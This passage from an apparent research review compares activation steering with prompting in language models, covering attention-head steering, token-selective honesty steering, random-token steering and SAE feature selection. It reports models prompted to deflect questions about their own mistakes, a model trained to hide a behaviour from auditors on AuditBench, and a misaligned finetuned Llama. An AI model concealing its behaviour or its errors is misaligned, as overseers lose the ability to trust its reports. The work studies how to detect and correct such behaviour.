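*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar correction into the language model. In its ParityTransformer, part of each layer receives only the highest-scoring features of the activation, so later layers can drop stray components that steering introduced. The ParityTransformer's highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering got stronger. But both scores are low, and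 training a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

Both studies compared their methods with other forms of steering but not with prompting, so it's unclear how much such corrections could narrow the gap between steering and prompting.

### Steering three attention heads

Another way to limit the damage is to steer a smaller part of the model. *Steering at the Source* proposes that steering the residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the persona, so the researchers looked for the place where personas first appear.

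They computed difference-in-means vectors for six personas throughout two models. The vectors changed direction sharply after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and then stayed much the same. Within that layer, they scored each attention head by the inner product

$$s_i = \langle c_i, c\rangle, \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is what head $i$ contributes to the persona vector and $c$ is the layer's total. If one head contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 1), the total is (3, 1) and the scores are 9 and 1. Three heads in each model scored highly for all six personas. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads.

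They compared places to steer by taking the highest persona score at each level of coherence and averaging these scores over coherence levels of at least 80 out of 100. For making Qwen humorous, this average was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream at the end of the layer and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. They tried both adding and suppressing each of the six personas, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

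The three exceptions on Llama were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the personas most relevant to safety. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3. The researchers suggest that harmful answers involve more than style.

Steering the heads worked especially well for suppressing a persona, which harms coherence less than adding one. When the researchers steered Llama against a prompt to be humorous, the suppression score was 100 with the heads, compared with 40.7 at the end of the layer. Steering can therefore override an instruction while keeping the text coherent.

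The heads also seem to be part of how a prompt works. When the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and switched off the high-scoring heads in three layers, the persona weakened sharply, while coherence and exam scores stayed stable. Switching off random heads had no such effect. Steering these heads may therefore do less damage partly because it acts where an instruction normally does. But the main experiments did not test whether steering expresses a persona as well as an instruction does. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to find and steer.

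### Steering only the tokens that need it

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) limit which tokens they steer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B a role in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw. The prompt told the model either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. They trained a linear probe on 50 such scenarios to distinguish honest from dishonest answers.

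The probe supplies a direction $v$ of length one and a boundary $m$. If a token's inner product with $v$, written $\rho$, is below the boundary, their first method moves it to a fixed target $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m, \qquad s = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\rho$ for honest answers. Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. A second method reflects the token across the boundary:

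$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Suppose the boundary is 2 and the target is 7. The first method moves tokens at 1 and 1.9 to 7 and leaves a token at 3 unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the second method moves the token at 1 to 3 but the one at 1.9 only to 2.1, so tokens just below the boundary hardly change.

The table gives honesty and coherence out of 100. The last three rows use the prompt to deflect.

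| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, coherence | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to be honest | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Prompt to deflect | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Move to target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Reflect across boundary | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

Steering recovered much of the lost honesty and made the text modestly less coherent, but no method matched the honest prompt. Choosing which tokens to steer did not clearly improve this trade-off. On Qwen, the simple fixed vector made the model more honest than either selective method did, at about the same coherence.

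Selective steering had more effect on other abilities. Llama scored 82.2 on MMLU without steering, 78.9 with reflection, and about 69 with the fixed vector. Its score was lowest with the target method, at 65.8, because many tokens in ordinary exam questions also fell below the honesty boundary. A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers in the training scenarios may therefore not reliably identify which tokens need steering in other text.

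The target was also far from typical, lying 36 standard deviations above the honest average at the best setting ($\alpha = 36$). This is less extreme than it sounds, because those statistics come from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Even so, the method does more to limit which tokens move than how far they move. The text remained fairly coherent, which suggests that a large model can tolerate a big departure along some directions.

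With the target method, Llama's honesty score was 42 when Herbster and colleagues steered only the model's answer, compared with 77 when they also steered the prompt. They think steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer.

The direction came from a probe. On Llama it was close to the difference-in-means direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so it is not a real exception to the view that predictive directions steer badly. On Qwen the average was 0.80.

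The honest prompt replaces the malicious instruction to deflect, so it is a reference point rather than a competing method. A direct comparison would keep that instruction and add a second one to be honest, perhaps repeated just before the answer. Steering might outperform prompting in that comparison, because the prompt would contain conflicting instructions.

The researchers also prompted Llama to be dismissive, then tested it in ten-turn conversations with an emotionally distressed user. All the methods kept the model compassionate. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector but stayed stable with reflection. This fits the idea that steered tokens build up in the attention cache, but doesn't prove it.

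### Steering a random half of the tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, leave the choice of tokens to chance:

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

where $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. They built $v$ from the ten SAE features whose activity differed most between texts with and without a behaviour. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to write less toxic text, or to express fear or sadness.

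On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens achieved more than 75% of the full effect. On Gemma, repetition and perplexity rose with the share of tokens steered away from toxicity.

Steering a random subset of tokens works well even though the choice ignores which tokens matter, which suggests that much of the usual steering is unnecessary. But at a fixed strength, steering half the tokens also halves the average steering per token. Steering every token at half strength would show whether skipping tokens helps or whether full strength was too strong. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which suggests that the total amount of steering matters.

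Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens of the prompt. This had less effect, which seems to conflict with the success of Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering. However, they chose at random once per text whether to steer, so at $p = 0.5$ about half the texts got no steering. When the amount of steering was equal, the better method depended on the task.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) concludes that a steering vector has to be added repeatedly to keep its effect. Adding a vector to one token after layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the next token's activation at that layer. But a vector added there can change that activation only by changing which word the model writes. The rest of its effect reaches later tokens through attention in higher layers, which this measurement didn't cover. The result is therefore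 not evidence against steering only some of the tokens.

In the study by Eshraghi and colleagues, random steering beat a tuned prompt in five of six combinations of model and task, and the prompt did better only for sadness on Gemma. The prompts were detailed, and the researchers had chosen the wording that worked best on separate examples. But the models were probably base versions, since their names in the paper lack the "Instruct" label and their unsteered outputs read like continuations of web pages. A base model may treat "You are a safety-first language model" as text to continue.

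Steering may therefore be most useful where a model can't follow instructions. However, this comparison relied on classifiers that detect toxicity or emotion but not incoherence. One steered continuation was a muddled account of a Covid infection that included "I'm scared of dying so please don't die", and the classifier gave the continuation a 98% probability of expressing fear.

### Tasks where steering beats an instruction

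Steering can also beat prompting on models that follow instructions. Morise asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write one question about a topic such as compulsory voting. A steering vector determined which of seven types of question the model wrote.

To choose SAE features for the vector, Morise compares how often each feature is active in two sets of texts. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_A$ in one set and $p_B$ in the other, the difference is

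$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty in bits. A feature with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and one that is equally common in both sets scores zero. The method estimates how a push would change these probabilities. It then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever brings the activations closest to those for the desired type of question. It excludes features that would move them too far from a broader set of texts, which in this experiment contained all seven types.

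The table shows the share of Gemma's questions that a judge assigned to the intended type. Steered questions had to average at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format.

| Type of question | Prompting | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Causes | 94.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Scope | 25.5% | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| Consequences | 100.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
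| Implementation | 75.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Evidence | 91.0% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
| Alternatives | 91.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

Steering beat prompting on five of the seven types, and did so on Llama too. On Gemma, about three-quarters of steering's average advantage at layer 31 comes from questions about scope. Prompting may have failed there because the instruction's meaning of "scope" differed from the judge's. The steering vectors had an advantage here because Morise built them from at least 10,000 examples of each type that the same judge model had already approved.

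For each type and layer, Morise also reports the best of 34 combinations of strength and feature budget, chosen on the same 200 topics used for the final score. This makes steering look somewhat better than it would on new topics. But the very high scores at nearly perfect fluency can't all be luck. An older SAE method also beat the prompt on four types at layer 31 and tied on a fifth, so the advantage doesn't depend on the new way of choosing features.

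This task suits steering well because the output is a single question, and the vector only has to shift the model among question types that would all be acceptable. Steering also worked alongside a prompt that named the topic and asked for one question. The experiments with Auto Steer also suggest that combining the two helps, since adding a written request to the intervention recovered some of the accuracy lost when the intervention was used alone.

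Steering also did better than an instruction at improving truthfulness in Gemma and at reducing unnecessary questions about clear requests, which the instruction increased. Prompting therefore does not always work better than steering, though a better prompt might have changed some of these results.

### Steering as a test instrument

Developers can also use steering to test a model before release, by changing its internal state and looking for behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. The output doesn't need to be as coherent as in everyday use, because one revealing answer can be enough to guide an investigation.

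Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty steering on AuditBench, in which an investigator agent looks for a behaviour that another model has learned to hide. The agent found the behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases with their steering as a tool, and in 42 to 44% without steering. The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool had reached only 35 to 39%, so the result depends heavily on how researchers steer the model. Herbster and colleagues credit the improvement to both their selective methods and their training examples.

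In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that steering had only a weak effect on honesty and that finetuning worked better, according to Herbster and colleagues, who think much of the difference comes from the training examples and the choice of layer. In their own tests, honesty steering worked even on a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on risky financial advice. With the target method, the model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 46.2% to 79.4%. But it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time, down from 40.7%.

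### A fairer comparison with prompting

To compare the methods decisively, researchers would find the strongest setting of each that keeps coherence within, say, two points of the unsteered model, and then compare how much of the behaviour appears. They would also have to measure accuracy and unrelated abilities, because the target method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points while the answers remained fairly coherent.

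Prompts and interventions should get the same amount of tuning. If researchers try 30 steering strengths, they should also try 30 prompts. They should choose the best of each on one set of questions and test them on another.

Tests over long conversations need a similar correction. Steering seemed to last longer than an instruction in the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, possibly just because it was applied more often. Repeating the instruction every few turns would test this explanation. Researchers should also vary how many tokens they steer.

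These tests should use current models, because most of the evidence comes from small models and the gap between steering and prompting may not close as models grow. Outsiders can run the tests on the best open models, but only the developers of closed models can steer them.

A single experiment could separate the explanations by steering with and without the diffusion correction, and with fixed and token-dependent strengths. If the correction alone made a fixed vector work as well as a tuned prompt, off-distribution activations would explain most of the gap between steering and prompting. If the gap closed only when the strength varied from token to token, the limits of a fixed vector would be the better explanation.
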